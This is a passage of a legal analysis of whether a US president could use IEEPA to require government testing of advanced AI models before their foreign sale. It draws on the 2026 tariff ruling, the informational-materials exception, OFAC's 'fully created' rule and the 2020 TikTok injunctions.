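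The second premise depends on how one describes the power. Presidents have banned exports under IEEPA and licensed exceptions since the Iranian hostage crisis. From 2001 to 2018 they also used the Act to keep the export regulations in force, and those regulations required licences for sensitive technology even when the buyer was in a friendly country. Companies had to submit many encryption products for a technical review before exporting them, which is similar to a test of an AI model. Developers would reply that a testing regime the president invented would be different, because earlier presidents were only preserving a system that Congress had designed and then let lapse.

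The third premise is the weakest. The tariffs failed because the Act contains no word for a tax, but it does contain "prohibit" and "exportation", and § 1702 lets the president act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". Justice Neil Gorsuch, the doctrine's strongest defender on the Court, wrote that Congress need not use any particular term so long as its meaning is clear. Licensing an export is much closer to the text than taxing an import. A court might still want more explicit authorisation before accepting that Congress had allowed the president to set safety standards for an entire technology, because the Act does not mention such standards.

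Developers could also argue that IEEPA should not be read to let a president bypass the Export Control Reform Act, Congress's statute on export licensing. Kagan raised a similar objection about tariffs. Congress's tariff statutes cap the rate, limit the duration or require an investigation first, and she objected that the government's reading of IEEPA would let any president escape those limits. The parallel is imperfect because the Export Control Reform Act gives Commerce wide discretion, so a president who used IEEPA instead would be escaping much weaker limits.

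### Do foreign affairs and emergencies deserve more latitude?

The government's general reply is that Congress deliberately writes emergency and foreign affairs laws broadly because nobody can predict the next crisis, and that judges who demand precise wording would defeat what Congress intended. The justices split three ways on this argument.

| Justices | Did the Act authorise the tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
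|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applied, despite the emergency and the effect on foreign affairs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Ordinary reading of the statute was enough, so the Court did not need it |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It does not apply in foreign affairs, and the Act was clear enough to satisfy it anyway |

Roberts, writing for his group, noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still running and quoted an old warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He argued that because Congress can hardly ever end an emergency, judges should expect it to use clear language when it grants emergency powers.

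He was more careful about foreign affairs. His group refused an exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, and he left aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Gorsuch wrote in a separate opinion that the doctrine may have less force where the president has some constitutional power of his own, as he does over the armed forces. The government could argue that keeping a cyberweapon from foreign enemies is such a case. Developers could answer that Congress holds the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that Gorsuch cited two scholars who think IEEPA has no obvious connection to the president's independent powers.

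Only three justices have applied the doctrine to IEEPA. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the part of Roberts's opinion that does so is not binding precedent. Kavanaugh added his own group of justices to Kagan's and counted six who would not use the doctrine in foreign affairs at all, but he still called the question open.

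Some law firms expect the ruling to have a wider effect. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) advises that challengers can now raise the major questions doctrine against sanctions and export restrictions, and that they should collect evidence that a claimed power is unprecedented. Willkie's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Liberation Day Tariffs* (2026) suggests that judges may be more willing to scrutinise other uses of IEEPA. Lawyers will probably make these arguments and judges will probably look more closely, but a developer could still lose. Even if it persuaded all of Roberts's group, it would need two more votes, most likely from Kagan's group, and Kagan described restrictions and controls on foreign commerce as exactly what the Act is for.

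The developer would do better to make the same points without naming the doctrine. Kagan also asks whether Congress has ever delegated such a power or would be likely to, and she calls this common sense. A scheme that used foreign sales to govern AI at home might fail her test. It would also fit poorly within the dissenters' exception for foreign affairs. Kavanaugh accepted that foreign policy measures often have large domestic effects, but he treated tariffs as foreign affairs partly because they do not apply to goods produced in America. That reasoning would be hard to extend to a review of American models before they reach American customers.

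### Licensing foreign sales that pass a test

The testing condition uses the power to ban as its starting point. In practice it might work like this:

1. The president declares an emergency over foreign hackers' use of advanced AI, or relies on an existing one.
2. An order prohibits American developers from giving foreign persons access to models above some threshold of capability.
3. Commerce issues regulations that promise a licence for any model that passes a government test of its hacking abilities.
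4. A developer submits its model. If it passes, the licence lets the developer serve foreign customers, perhaps on the condition that it keeps certain safeguards in place and reports serious misuse.

Similarly, OFAC's sanctions licences can already require the holder to keep records, report on its activities or deal only with approved parties. If the holder breaks a condition, the original ban applies again, along with its penalties.

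The testing condition differs from an ordinary sanctions programme in two ways. A sanctions programme begins with a foreign target, such as a government or a terrorist group, and an official deciding on a licence asks who the customer is and what the goods are for. Under the testing condition, officials would begin with an American product and ask whether it is safe enough to sell to anybody abroad. In most sanctions programmes the government also wants the ban itself, and licences are exceptions. Here officials would expect to license most models, and the ban exists mainly to make developers take the test. The old export regulations are a better precedent because they too began with the product.

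The power to ban a sale usually includes the power to set terms for it, since the Act names licences as a means of using its powers. But the tariff ruling suggests this is not automatic. The government argued that a power to prohibit imports must include the smaller power to charge for them, and it lost because the charge was a different kind of measure. So a court would have to ask whether a condition is itself a restriction or control on the foreign transaction. Requiring a test of the model the foreign customer will use looks like one. It is similar to Kagan's example of a quarantine, which holds goods until somebody has checked them.

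Other conditions would be harder to defend. For example, officials might refuse to license a foreign sale unless the developer also delayed its release to Americans. That delay is not a term of the foreign sale, and officials could not order it directly if the domestic sales involve no foreign interest. A condition with no link to the declared threat would also fail, on the trade court's reading, to "deal with" the emergency.

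Fees are the most obvious legal risk after the 2026 ruling. Arnold & Porter thinks fees imposed under a general power to "regulate" are now especially vulnerable. A modest fee that covers the cost of a test might survive as part of running a licensing system. A fee set as a share of the developer's foreign revenue would look like a tax, and because it would fall on exports, the constitutional ban on export taxes could block it even if IEEPA allowed it.

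Delay could hurt a developer as much as refusal, because a six-month test would use up most of the model's commercial life. IEEPA offers little help, because the government could have banned the foreign sales for those six months anyway. The developer would have to argue under the Administrative Procedure Act that the delay was unreasonable or that officials had treated it worse than its competitors without a good reason.

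### Could the government compel a developer to hand over its model?

A licence condition pressures a developer but leaves it free to refuse. The Act also lets the president "direct and compel", which sounds like a power to demand the model outright.

Presidents have used those words to move property. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court upheld orders that made American banks transfer frozen assets owned by Iran so that the United States could carry out its agreement to free the hostages. The power to "compel", like the power to "prohibit", applies only to property in which there is a foreign interest. An American developer's weights normally belong to the developer alone, and a foreign customer's interest in its own contract does not let the president demand the weights.

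The government would have a better case against a foreign developer. If a Chinese company stored its model weights on a server in Virginia, the weights would be foreign property within American jurisdiction, and an order to give government testers access would fit the words of the Act. It is more doubtful that the government could take a permanent copy for its own use. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that a 1941 amendment to the older law let the government seize foreign property and use it for American purposes, and that Congress left this wording out of IEEPA. The Act has a separate confiscation power, but it applies only during armed hostilities or after an attack.

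Officials could also try using their power to demand records and reports. A developer might have to disclose its own safety tests of a model it planned to sell abroad, along with its foreign contracts and customer records. The items the Act requires a person to produce include books of account, contracts, letters and "other papers". A judge would have to interpret the Act generously to find that these include a model's weights, or that a duty to produce documents includes a duty to let officials run experiments.

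The government would therefore probably rely on the licence for an American model. It might not need the weights, since testers can learn a lot through remote access, although some tests work better with the weights or with safeguards switched off. The developer could still decline the test and sell only to Americans, but that would be expensive for a company that earns much of its revenue abroad.

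## The informational-materials exception and how the government has read it

An order can respond to a real emergency, cover property in which a foreigner has an interest, take an action that IEEPA authorizes, and still be unlawful because of what it restricts. Section 1702(b)(3) denies the president any power under IEEPA over most imports and exports of information. Lawyers often call it the Berman Amendment, after Howard Berman, the California congressman who proposed it. Congress passed it in 1988 and widened it in 1994, both times because it thought the Treasury was hindering the exchange of books, films and art. The Treasury has always read the amendment more narrowly than its sponsors wanted.

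### What the words cover

Under IEEPA, the president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of "any information or informational materials". Because the exception bars regulation as well as prohibition, the president can't use IEEPA to ban a covered export, require a licence for it or attach conditions to it.

"Directly or indirectly" was aimed at a Treasury practice from before 1988. Americans could import Cuban books and records for sale only if they paid into a blocked account that the Cuban seller couldn't draw on, which gave the seller little reason to ship anything. The phrase has limits. OFAC refused Daniel Walsh a licence to travel to Cuba to buy political posters, and he argued that the refusal indirectly regulated poster imports, as *Information Wants to Be Free* recounts. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in 1991. The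 phrase mattered again in the 2020 rulings that blocked a ban on TikTok, including the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020).

The exception applies to trade "whether commercial or otherwise". Masood Kalantari bought the North American rights to three Farsi films from their owners in Iran. For two of them, he agreed to pay a $10,000 deposit and then half the net profits. When he sued a television company for broadcasting the films without permission, it argued that the embargo on Iran made his purchase invalid. The Ninth Circuit rejected that defence in *Kalantari v. NITV, Inc* (2003), holding that an American may pay an Iranian for a film and also acquire its copyright. The ruling, which binds federal trial courts in California, means that a company does not lose the exception by charging for its information.

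The phrase "regardless of format or medium of transmission" dates from 1994 and covers information transmitted across the border with no physical copy for customs officers to inspect.

The clause then gives a dozen examples, and the words "including but not limited to" leave the list open. Some are kinds of work, such as films, artworks and news wire feeds. Others, such as tapes and CD-ROMs, are storage media that can hold almost anything. Software is not on the list, although shops sold plenty of it on CD-ROM in 1994.

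### Exports that stay under the president's control

The exception's closing words let the president still regulate two groups of exports. The first is exports that the government controls under section 5 (national security) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, or under section 6 (foreign policy) to the extent that the controls promote policies against terrorism or the spread of weapons. The second is exports involving acts that chapter 37 of the federal criminal code forbids, such as espionage and disclosing classified information. The exception therefore doesn't protect an engineer who sends a controlled missile design to Tehran on microfilm.

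Both carve-backs apply only to exports. An order keeping a foreign developer's model out of the United States could not rely on either.

The export carve-back now has a gap because it cites repealed provisions. In 2018 Congress repealed all but three sections of the 1979 act, as Casey and colleagues note, and sections 5 and 6 were among those repealed. The Export Control Reform Act replaced them, but Congress left the old citation in § 1702(b)(3). OFAC's regulations have the same problem. CustomsMobile's *Information or informational materials* reproduces a definition, as of February 2026, that still refers to items that "thereafter become" controlled under section 5, although items can no longer be controlled under that section.

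Courts could deal with this in three ways:

- They could read the citation literally. Nothing is controlled under a repealed section, so the carve-back is empty and the exception protects even sensitive technical information from an IEEPA order.
- They could freeze it. Under a canon that the Supreme Court restated in 2019, a statute that cites another by section number takes in the text as it stood at the time. The carve-back would then survive, but perhaps not for technology that Commerce first controlled under the 2018 act.
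- They could treat the 2018 act as the successor to the old one and carry the reference over.

The Justice Department took something like the third course in its 2025 rules on sales of Americans' personal data to hostile countries. Its definition, in the eCFR's *Information or informational materials*, drops the citation and excludes items "controlled for export" to the extent that the controls promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism. A court would probably want to avoid the literal reading, because Congress was strengthening export controls in 2018 and gave no sign of wanting to free sensitive technology from sanctions. The choice between the other two readings remains open, and it matters for AI because any control on advanced models would be newer than the repeal.

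The exception limits only IEEPA, so the problem arises when the president relies on an IEEPA order alone. It doesn't affect an export control that Commerce issues under the 2018 act.

### Paintings and a live broadcast

Before 1988, customs officers seized several shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries. Importers had little constitutional protection. In 1968 a federal appeals court in New York upheld embargo rules that stopped people from importing foreign publications, reasoning that the rules were meant to keep dollars from hostile governments.

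Congress put the Berman Amendment in a large trade act and added the same words to the Trading with the Enemy Act, which still governed the embargo on Cuba. The best evidence of the amendment's purpose is a 1987 House committee report. In it, the committee cited an American Bar Association principle that the government should not ban imports of ideas and information whose circulation the First Amendment protects. The committee added that the principle applied equally to exports.

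OFAC rewrote its Cuba rules in February 1989. The new rules exempted information "recorded in tangible form", but not "intangible items, such as telecommunications transmissions" or anything "not fully created and in existence" on the date of the deal. Two lawsuits soon tested the limits of OFAC's authority.

The first case began in Miami, where the Cuban Museum had angered many exiles by auctioning work by artists who still lived in Cuba. One buyer set fire to the painting he had bought, and somebody bombed the museum. In May 1989, customs agents searched the home and office of Ramon Cernuda, a museum officer, and took about 200 paintings. The government argued that a painting is merely aesthetic and conveys no information. In *Cernuda v. Heavey* (1989), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida disagreed and ordered the paintings returned. Judge Kenneth Ryskamp pointed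 to Picasso's "Guernica". He also noted that the museum's opponents called the Cuban work propaganda, and wrote that propaganda is still information, though it may be skewed.

Ryskamp accepted that he owed OFAC "great deference" but found its reading unreasonable. OFAC had relied on a letter explaining that paintings are not "publications", though nobody had claimed they were. One of OFAC's own published examples allowed an American to import the master copy of a Cuban film and pay for the rights, and Ryskamp saw no reason to treat a painting differently. The government said that Cernuda could exhibit the paintings without a licence but could not auction them. Ryskamp answered that if they were informational materials, the words "commercial or otherwise" protected both exhibiting and auctioning them.

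The government won the second case, *Capital Cities/ABC, Inc. v. Brady* (1990), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The television network ABC had agreed to pay $8.7 million for exclusive live rights to the 1991 Pan American Games in Havana, with three-quarters of the money going to the Cuban host. ABC sued after OFAC refused a licence on those terms. OFAC had suggested that ABC either pay the rights fee into a blocked account or buy videotapes of the games without helping to fund them.

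Judge John Sprizzo found that "informational materials" could mean only physical objects or could also include intangible things such as ideas. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, a court facing an unclear statute had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable, so Sprizzo accepted OFAC's. Berman had written to OFAC that his amendment covered telecommunications, but Sprizzo gave the letter little weight because Berman wrote it after the dispute began. Sprizzo also thought OFAC could rationally believe that paying Cuba for a future event would help its government more than paying for a finished tape.

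### Congress widens the exception

In 1994 Congress amended the clause under the title "Free Trade in Ideas". It added "information" before "informational materials", added artworks and news wire feeds to the list, and inserted the phrase about formats and media. These changes confirmed the result in *Cernuda* and removed OFAC's distinction between tangible and intangible information, one of the grounds on which ABC had lost. The same amendment added the carve-back for section 6 export controls as a concession to the government.

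The committee that negotiated the final text said that Congress had always meant the exception to have "a broad scope" and that the Treasury had interpreted it "narrowly and restrictively". *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) quotes another passage of the committee's report, which says that no embargo may restrict information the First Amendment protects. But the committee also wrote that the amendment addressed only "some" of the Treasury's restrictive readings. It gave as examples limits on the type of information and on the method of sending it, and did not mention works that do not exist yet.

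OFAC kept that rule and added other limits. Its current definition counts an artwork as informational only if it falls under one of three headings in the American customs tariff, a test that is not in the statute. Museums wanting to lend art to Cuba were still asking the Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) to confirm that they didn't need a licence.

### The "fully created" rule

OFAC put the rule in its regulations for the Iran embargo in 1995 and repeated it in other sanctions programmes. The Iran version, which FindLaw reproduces, denies the exemption to transactions related to three things:

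1. information "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction;
2. the "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of informational materials;
3. marketing and business consulting services.

Under this rule an American may buy a finished Iranian novel but may not pay an advance for an unwritten one or help produce it. OFAC does allow prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated magazines, even though the subscriber is paying for issues that don't exist yet. It has also reversed itself on details, banning royalty payments to people in Iran in April 1999 and dropping the ban that November.

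The reasoning depends on a distinction between goods and services. A finished book is a good that can be imported, but writing, editing or promoting one is a service, and OFAC's *Guidance on Informational Materials* explains that the Iran rules forbid Americans to export services to Iran. The rule stops people from presenting a contract for services as trade in information. But before nearly any work is published, somebody pays for it, changes it or helps to finish it.

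### Editing Iranian authors

That difficulty became public in September 2003, when OFAC answered an inquiry from the IEEE, an association of engineers that publishes scientific journals. The IEEE wanted to know what it could do with papers by Iranian authors. OFAC's answer followed from its rule:

1. A manuscript that an Iranian engineer has finished is fully created, so an American journal may publish it as it stands.
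2. An editor who reorders its paragraphs, corrects its grammar or replaces badly chosen words may produce a "substantively altered or enhanced" work.
3. The exemption does not cover altering or enhancing a work, and the editor is also performing a service for somebody in Iran.
4. The journal therefore needs a licence to edit the paper.

A journal could publish an Iranian chemist's paper as written but might commit a crime by correcting its mistakes. In April 2004 OFAC partly retreated and told the IEEE in a letter that its peer review and copy-editing were exempt. The letter dealt with one publisher's procedures and didn't help anyone who wanted to commission a new book.

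In September 2004, Arcade Publishing and organisations representing American publishers, university presses and writers sued in New York. Shirin Ebadi, an Iranian lawyer who had won the 2003 Nobel Peace Prize, and her American literary agency sued in October. She wanted to write a memoir for American readers with American help, but because the book didn't exist yet, the rule blocked both her advance and the editing.

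OFAC issued a general licence that December for publishing with authors in Iran, Cuba and Sudan. It let Americans commission, edit and market books, journals and newspapers, but it did not cover dealings with those countries' governments. The licence solved most of the practical problem before any court had decided whether the rule was lawful. Ebadi's memoir came out in the United States in 2006.

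The publishers had argued that they needed no licence because Congress had removed the whole subject from the president's authority. The difference matters because OFAC can narrow or withdraw a licence but can't repeal a statutory exception. The version of the Iran licence in the eCFR also has limits. It does not allow Americans to hire Iranian publishing houses or translators unless the work is mainly for distribution in Iran, and it excludes services for the "development, production, or design of software".

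### Software and technical data

OFAC has always treated software differently from ordinary publications. Its Iran rules deny the exemption to exports of software subject to the Commerce Department's export regulations, and a federal judge in Arizona upheld this approach in 2008, according to Casey and colleagues. Those regulations generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain freely, so a program's status can depend on whether its author has published it.

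The leading software case concerns ChemPlan, a program that Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer, marketed to Iranian organisations. It projected demand for chemicals from variables the user chose, which helped the user plan new industry. Amirnazmi argued that the exception protected the program and that OFAC had no authority to limit the exception to finished works. The Third Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011). According to *Court Upholds Iranian Trade Sanctions* (2011), a blog summary of the ruling, the judges stressed that ChemPlan was "dynamic" and held that the "fully created" rule was a permissible reading of the statute. They also rejected his argument that the rule was too vague to support a criminal conviction.

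The case gives the government a useful precedent for software that produces new results for each user. It is less clear what "fully created" means for such a program, because its code may be complete when it is sold even though the user's next projection doesn't exist yet.

The Justice Department's 2025 data rules go further than OFAC's. They limit the exception to "expressive material" and exclude data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". They also apply the older exclusions to data. A dataset assembled to a customer's specifications does not count as fully created when the parties sign the contract, and linking existing databases to match records about the same person counts as altering them. These definitions apply only to the Justice Department's programme, but a president who wanted an IEEPA order on AI could copy them.

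### Does the rule contradict the statute?

Congress protected "any" information and didn't say that it must already exist. OFAC's rule that it must is hard to reconcile with one of Congress's own examples, the news wire, because subscribers pay for reports on events that haven't happened yet. OFAC's exemption for magazine subscriptions suggests that it saw the problem. The 1994 committee also said the statute already covered transactions "incident" to importing or exporting information, and paying an advance or correcting a manuscript looks like such a transaction. A ban on editing also restricts publication indirectly, since few journals will print a paper they aren't allowed to correct.

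The government's best answer is that OFAC had the "fully created" rule in 1989, and Congress knowingly left it in place in 1994 while correcting other restrictions. In the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the Justice Department called this a "conscious preservation" of the power to regulate unfinished work. It added that the rule balances IEEPA's two purposes, denying support to hostile regimes and letting ideas circulate. Hiring an Iranian state studio to make a film could give Tehran money and work in a way that buying an existing film does not.

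The legislative history only partly supports the government. Congress may leave a rule alone because it approves of the rule or because the negotiators couldn't agree. A committee that complains of narrow readings and says it is fixing some of them has not clearly endorsed the rest.

The newer limit to "expressive" material has a separate weakness. The Justice Department argues that Congress's examples are all works of expression or media that carry them. But the carve-backs restore the president's power to restrict controlled technology and defence secrets, and Congress would have had little reason to include them if the exception had never covered technical information. The government could reply that a technical manual is expressive as well as useful, so the carve-backs would still remove some material from the exception. That reply would make it harder to exclude information merely because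 it is technical.

### Reading the exception without deference to agencies

For thirty-five years, the government's reading had to be only reasonable, not the best one, and the courts in *Capital Cities* and *Amirnazmi* reviewed it by that standard. That deference ended in 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges may still consider an agency's view but need not accept it.

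The Justice Department answers that IEEPA is a special case. *Loper Bright* recognised that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term, and § 1704 of IEEPA allows "regulations prescribing definitions" where these are "necessary for the exercise of the authorities granted". If a court agrees, it should let the government define "informational materials" within reasonable limits. The department also says that its reading is the best one even without deference.

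Developers could reply that the power to write definitions exists to help the president use the authority Congress granted, and § 1702(b) lists what Congress did not grant. It would be odd if an agency could enlarge its own powers by redefining the exception. Developers could also point out that even where Congress has delegated a definition, judges must still decide how far the delegation goes.

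The other reply is that OFAC's Iran regulations define "information or informational materials" in one section and put the "fully created" rule in another, on exempt transactions, so the rule doesn't look like a definition. The Justice Department avoided this problem in 2025 by moving the rule into the definition. In the Tornado Cash case, the Fifth Circuit worked out the meaning of "property" for itself even though OFAC had defined that word too, which suggests that § 1704 won't always persuade a court.

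*Loper Bright* left in place what courts had already decided under *Chevron*, so trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware must still follow *Amirnazmi*. *Capital Cities* is a much weaker precedent because it is a trial court's decision, which binds no other judge, and it interprets wording that Congress replaced in 1994. In California, *Kalantari* described the "fully created" rule without ruling on whether it was valid, because the three films were already finished.

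A judge who considers the rule afresh might well keep part of it. An American firm that builds something to order for a sanctioned government is selling its labour, and the whole contract is hard to call an export of information. But correcting an author's grammar, or transmitting an event as it happens, is much closer to what Congress described in 1994. Judges may also still defer to the president about the danger itself, because that deference comes from the courts' caution in foreign affairs and does not depend on *Chevron*.

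## The TikTok injunctions and the ban on indirect regulation

Courts have examined the phrase "directly or indirectly" most closely in three 2020 rulings on TikTok, a Chinese-owned app for sharing short videos. The Commerce Department had forbidden American companies to supply the services that kept the app running, but it had not forbidden Americans to post or watch videos. The judges had to decide whether the order was an indirect ban on the videos themselves. Officials could use the same method to stop an AI service, by ordering cloud companies and app stores to drop it.

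### A ban on services

On 6 August 2020 Trump (2020), in *Executive Order 13942*, used the existing emergency over foreign communications technology to act against TikTok and its Beijing owner, ByteDance. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party might use the location data and the browsing and search histories that TikTok collected to track federal employees, gather material for blackmail or spy on companies. He also named the app's content as a danger, citing reports that TikTok censored posts about the Hong Kong protests and China's treatment of the Uyghurs, and warning that the party might use the app to spread disinformation.

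Trump left the details to Commerce, which had 45 days to choose the dealings with ByteDance that it would ban. The department's list, in the Federal Register's *Identification of Prohibited Transactions To Implement Executive Order 13942* (2020), covered five kinds of business:

1. distributing or updating the app through an app store;
2. hosting the app on internet servers;
3. content delivery, which keeps copies of videos on servers near the viewer so that they load faster;
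4. direct arrangements with other networks to carry TikTok's traffic;
5. using TikTok's code, functions or services in other software in the United States.

The first ban was to begin on 27 September and the other four on 12 November. Commerce wrote that they applied only to "business-to-business transactions", and it expressly exempted the exchange of information among TikTok's users. An American who already had the app could therefore lawfully keep using it for as long as it worked.

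Officials didn't expect the app to work for long. In an internal memorandum, they predicted that the first ban would improve security the most, because it would keep out new users and stop existing ones from updating. The later date for the other bans left time for a sale. Trump had separately ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business under the supervision of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency group that reviews foreign takeovers.

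### September: the app stores

TikTok and ByteDance sued in Washington on 18 September. Judge Carl Nichols heard arguments on 27 September and ruled the same day, hours before the app-store ban was due to begin. He blocked only that ban, because the others were more than six weeks away.

Judge Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia treated the videos, photographs and art on TikTok as plainly informational, and much of this material crossed borders. TikTok told the court that American posts could make up 60 per cent of the content in its foreign markets. Nichols found that the "purpose and effect" of the bans was to reduce the number of Americans on the platform, eventually to zero, and concluded that the bans regulated the exchange of information at least indirectly.

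The government mainly answered that it had restricted only dealings between businesses and had done nothing to users. Nichols pointed out that the exception protects information "whether commercial or otherwise". Congress would have had no reason to mention commerce if a ban on business dealings could never count as regulating information. He also accepted TikTok's comparison with a news wire, one of the statute's examples. Both mainly carry information to other people, and the exception applies whatever the "medium of transmission".

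The government also argued that Congress could not have meant to create an "IEEPA-free zone" where the president could not stop a foreign state from dominating the country's data services. Nichols thought there was "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the text. Congress had expressly protected news wires, even though a hostile government could spread misinformation through them too.

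Nichols spent less time on the government's claim that the carve-back for espionage applied. He did not find it plausible that users' films and photographs, or even their personal details, were defence secrets. The government mentioned the Treasury's "fully created" rule only in passing, and Nichols replied that users can film a video with their phone's camera before they open TikTok, so it is already finished when the app receives it.

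TikTok also relied on IEEPA's exception for personal communications, which has been in the Act since 1977. It covers "any postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that does not transfer "anything of value". The government argued that some TikTok posts are worth money, and that all of them benefit TikTok by keeping people on the platform. Nichols agreed that some posts have economic value but noted that a great many comments and private messages between friends have none. The government's second argument would also exclude letters, which the exception expressly covers, because they bring business to whoever delivers them.

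On the remaining requirements for an injunction, TikTok showed that it had been gaining 424,000 American users a day and that people who leave a social network seldom return. Nichols found "ample evidence" that China threatened national security, but less evidence that TikTok itself did. He deferred somewhat to the government's judgment on security but still ruled against the government, because the public has little interest in keeping an unlawful measure in force.

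### October: three people who made videos for a living

Three TikTok users, Douglas Marland, Cosette Rinab and Alec Chambers, brought the second case. Each had more than a million followers and earned money from their videos. Rinab charged companies $5,000 to $10,000 per video, and Chambers had made $12,000 promoting a brand of chewing gum. Judge Wendy Beetlestone refused them emergency relief on 26 September, but on 30 October she blocked Commerce's whole list. Her order applied nationwide because the hosting companies served the app as a whole and could not keep it running only for the three plaintiffs and their followers.

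In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), the government presented a more developed version of its argument to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. It said that the exception applies only when the object of a measure is to regulate information. The object here was TikTok's commercial dealings, so any harm to videos was "incidental". Judge Beetlestone answered that Congress had rejected this reading in 1988. Courts had previously upheld embargoes that kept out books and magazines, on the grounds that the burden on readers was incidental to a commercial purpose. Congress added the word "indirectly" to change that, so she focused on the effect of the bans more than on what officials intended. The bans would cut off more than 100 million Americans from each other and from about 600 million users abroad, which was enough for the exception to apply.

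When the government warned that her approach would ruin the president's power to freeze assets, she accepted that a freeze might burden information so "tangentially" that the exception would not apply. Where a freeze did regulate information, she said, Congress had already decided that the president could not impose it. She likewise said that Congress had created the "IEEPA-free zone."

Beetlestone was also bound by *Amirnazmi*, in which the Third Circuit upheld the "fully created" rule. The two sides argued about whether a TikTok video "exists" before its maker opens the app. She avoided what she called a "technical and metaphysical debate" by asking why the Third Circuit had accepted the rule. That court had distinguished widely circulated information in a standard form from material made to one buyer's specifications. Restricting custom work does little harm to the general exchange of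 ideas, but closing a platform with hundreds of millions of users does a great deal. This reasoning helped TikTok, though it could hurt a service that writes a different answer for every customer.

Because she found for the three users under the informational-materials exception, she did not decide whether the bans also violated the exception for personal communications. She also observed that the government had described the national security danger largely in terms of what China "could" do.

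### December: what the government was trying to control

TikTok's own case returned to Nichols, who blocked all five bans on 7 December. Beetlestone's order already protected the app, but the government had appealed against it, and TikTok could have permanently lost users during even a short gap between the two orders.

This time Nichols explained "indirectly" at length, and he disagreed with Beetlestone about what it means. The argument in the second opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia runs as follows:

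1. To regulate something indirectly is to control it by way of something else.
2. A route can be direct or indirect only if it leads somewhere, so a regulation must have a goal before anyone can call it indirect.
3. A measure therefore breaks the exception if information is among the things the government set out to control, whatever route it took.
4. If information suffers only because the government was pursuing some other goal, the burden is incidental and the exception does not forbid it.

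The court applied the purpose-based test that the government had asked for, but the government lost because of what officials had written before the lawsuit. Its lawyers said the bans were about data security and quoted a passage near the end of Commerce's memorandum that gave the objective as preventing the collection of Americans' data. Nichols read the rest of the memorandum and Trump's order. Both also named propaganda as a danger, and stopping propaganda means controlling information.

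He held that the data goal failed too. Commerce had listed "text, images, video, and audio" among the data that China might use, for example to train face and voice recognition software, and keeping that material from China meant stopping Americans from exporting videos and pictures. This half of the ruling is more debatable. Unlike the videos that users post, the location logs that the app records automatically are not published. If Commerce had confined its concerns and its bans to data like these logs, the government could have argued much more convincingly that it was not targeting anything the exception protects.

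Nichols illustrated his test with the *New York Times*. If the government shut down the newspaper for smuggling drugs along with its copies, that might not indirectly regulate news. But if the government shut it down to keep out Russian propaganda, the exception would apply, even if officials acted only through the paper's banks, ink suppliers or web hosts.

For the same reason, Nichols rejected the Treasury's "fully created" rule as the government used it. The rule treats services such as marketing as always open to regulation. Nichols thought many restrictions on marketing are probably lawful, but that officials could also restrict marketing to control the book or film it promotes. This part of his ruling is hard to reconcile with *Amirnazmi*.

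The government's one new statutory argument relied on a 2014 law in which Congress allowed presidents to use IEEPA against people who steal American trade secrets online. The government took this as a sign that IEEPA could be used against internet companies. Nichols and Beetlestone both answered that measures against online spying are still subject to the exceptions in § 1702(b).

On personal communications, Nichols also interpreted "anything of value" to mean value that passes between the people communicating, such as money one sends to the other, and not a platform's profit from carrying the message. He reasoned that telephone companies and postal services always gain something from the messages they carry, yet Congress protected telephone calls and letters.

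TikTok also won on a separate ground under the Administrative Procedure Act, which treats an agency's action as arbitrary if the agency ignored an obvious alternative. Commerce's memorandum described TikTok as an "immitigable risk" unless ByteDance sold it completely, and talks about a sale were under way. Yet the bans would have taken effect on 12 November even if ByteDance had sold the app. Nichols was less sure about TikTok's other proposals, such as having the American company Oracle store its users' data, because they might not have removed the danger.

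An AI developer could use this argument whether or not the exception protects its model. If the Commerce Department wrote that a model was too dangerous for foreign customers unless it passed a safety test, and then banned foreign access without considering a test, it would repeat its 2020 mistake. But the department could fix this fairly easily by explaining why a test would not be enough.

### Effect or goal?

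The TikTok bans failed under both readings of "indirectly", but the readings can lead to different results in other cases. Judge Beetlestone looked at a measure's effect on the flow of information and allowed only slight or remote effects, while Judge Nichols looked at what officials were trying to control and allowed side effects, perhaps even large ones.

Both opinions had to account for *Walsh v. Brady* (Williams, 1991), in which the appeals court ruled against Daniel Walsh, a dealer who wanted to go to Cuba to buy posters. The court deferred to the Treasury's view that travel was "too tangential" to the import of posters. In September, Nichols distinguished the case on the ground that the TikTok bans were more closely tied to information than the travel restriction was, since TikTok exists to let people communicate. By December, he was relying instead on the Treasury's goals. It had restricted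 travel to deny Cuba hard currency and to make a political statement, goals unrelated to posters.

Beetlestone's test fits the history better, because the embargoes that Congress was reacting to in 1988 kept out books mainly as a side effect. A strict version of Nichols's test could allow much of what Congress was trying to stop. He partly avoided this result. The old rule required payments for Cuban books to go into blocked accounts, and he treated it as aimed at information because it expressly mentioned such materials. He would find it harder to condemn a general ban on paying Cubans that didn't mention books.

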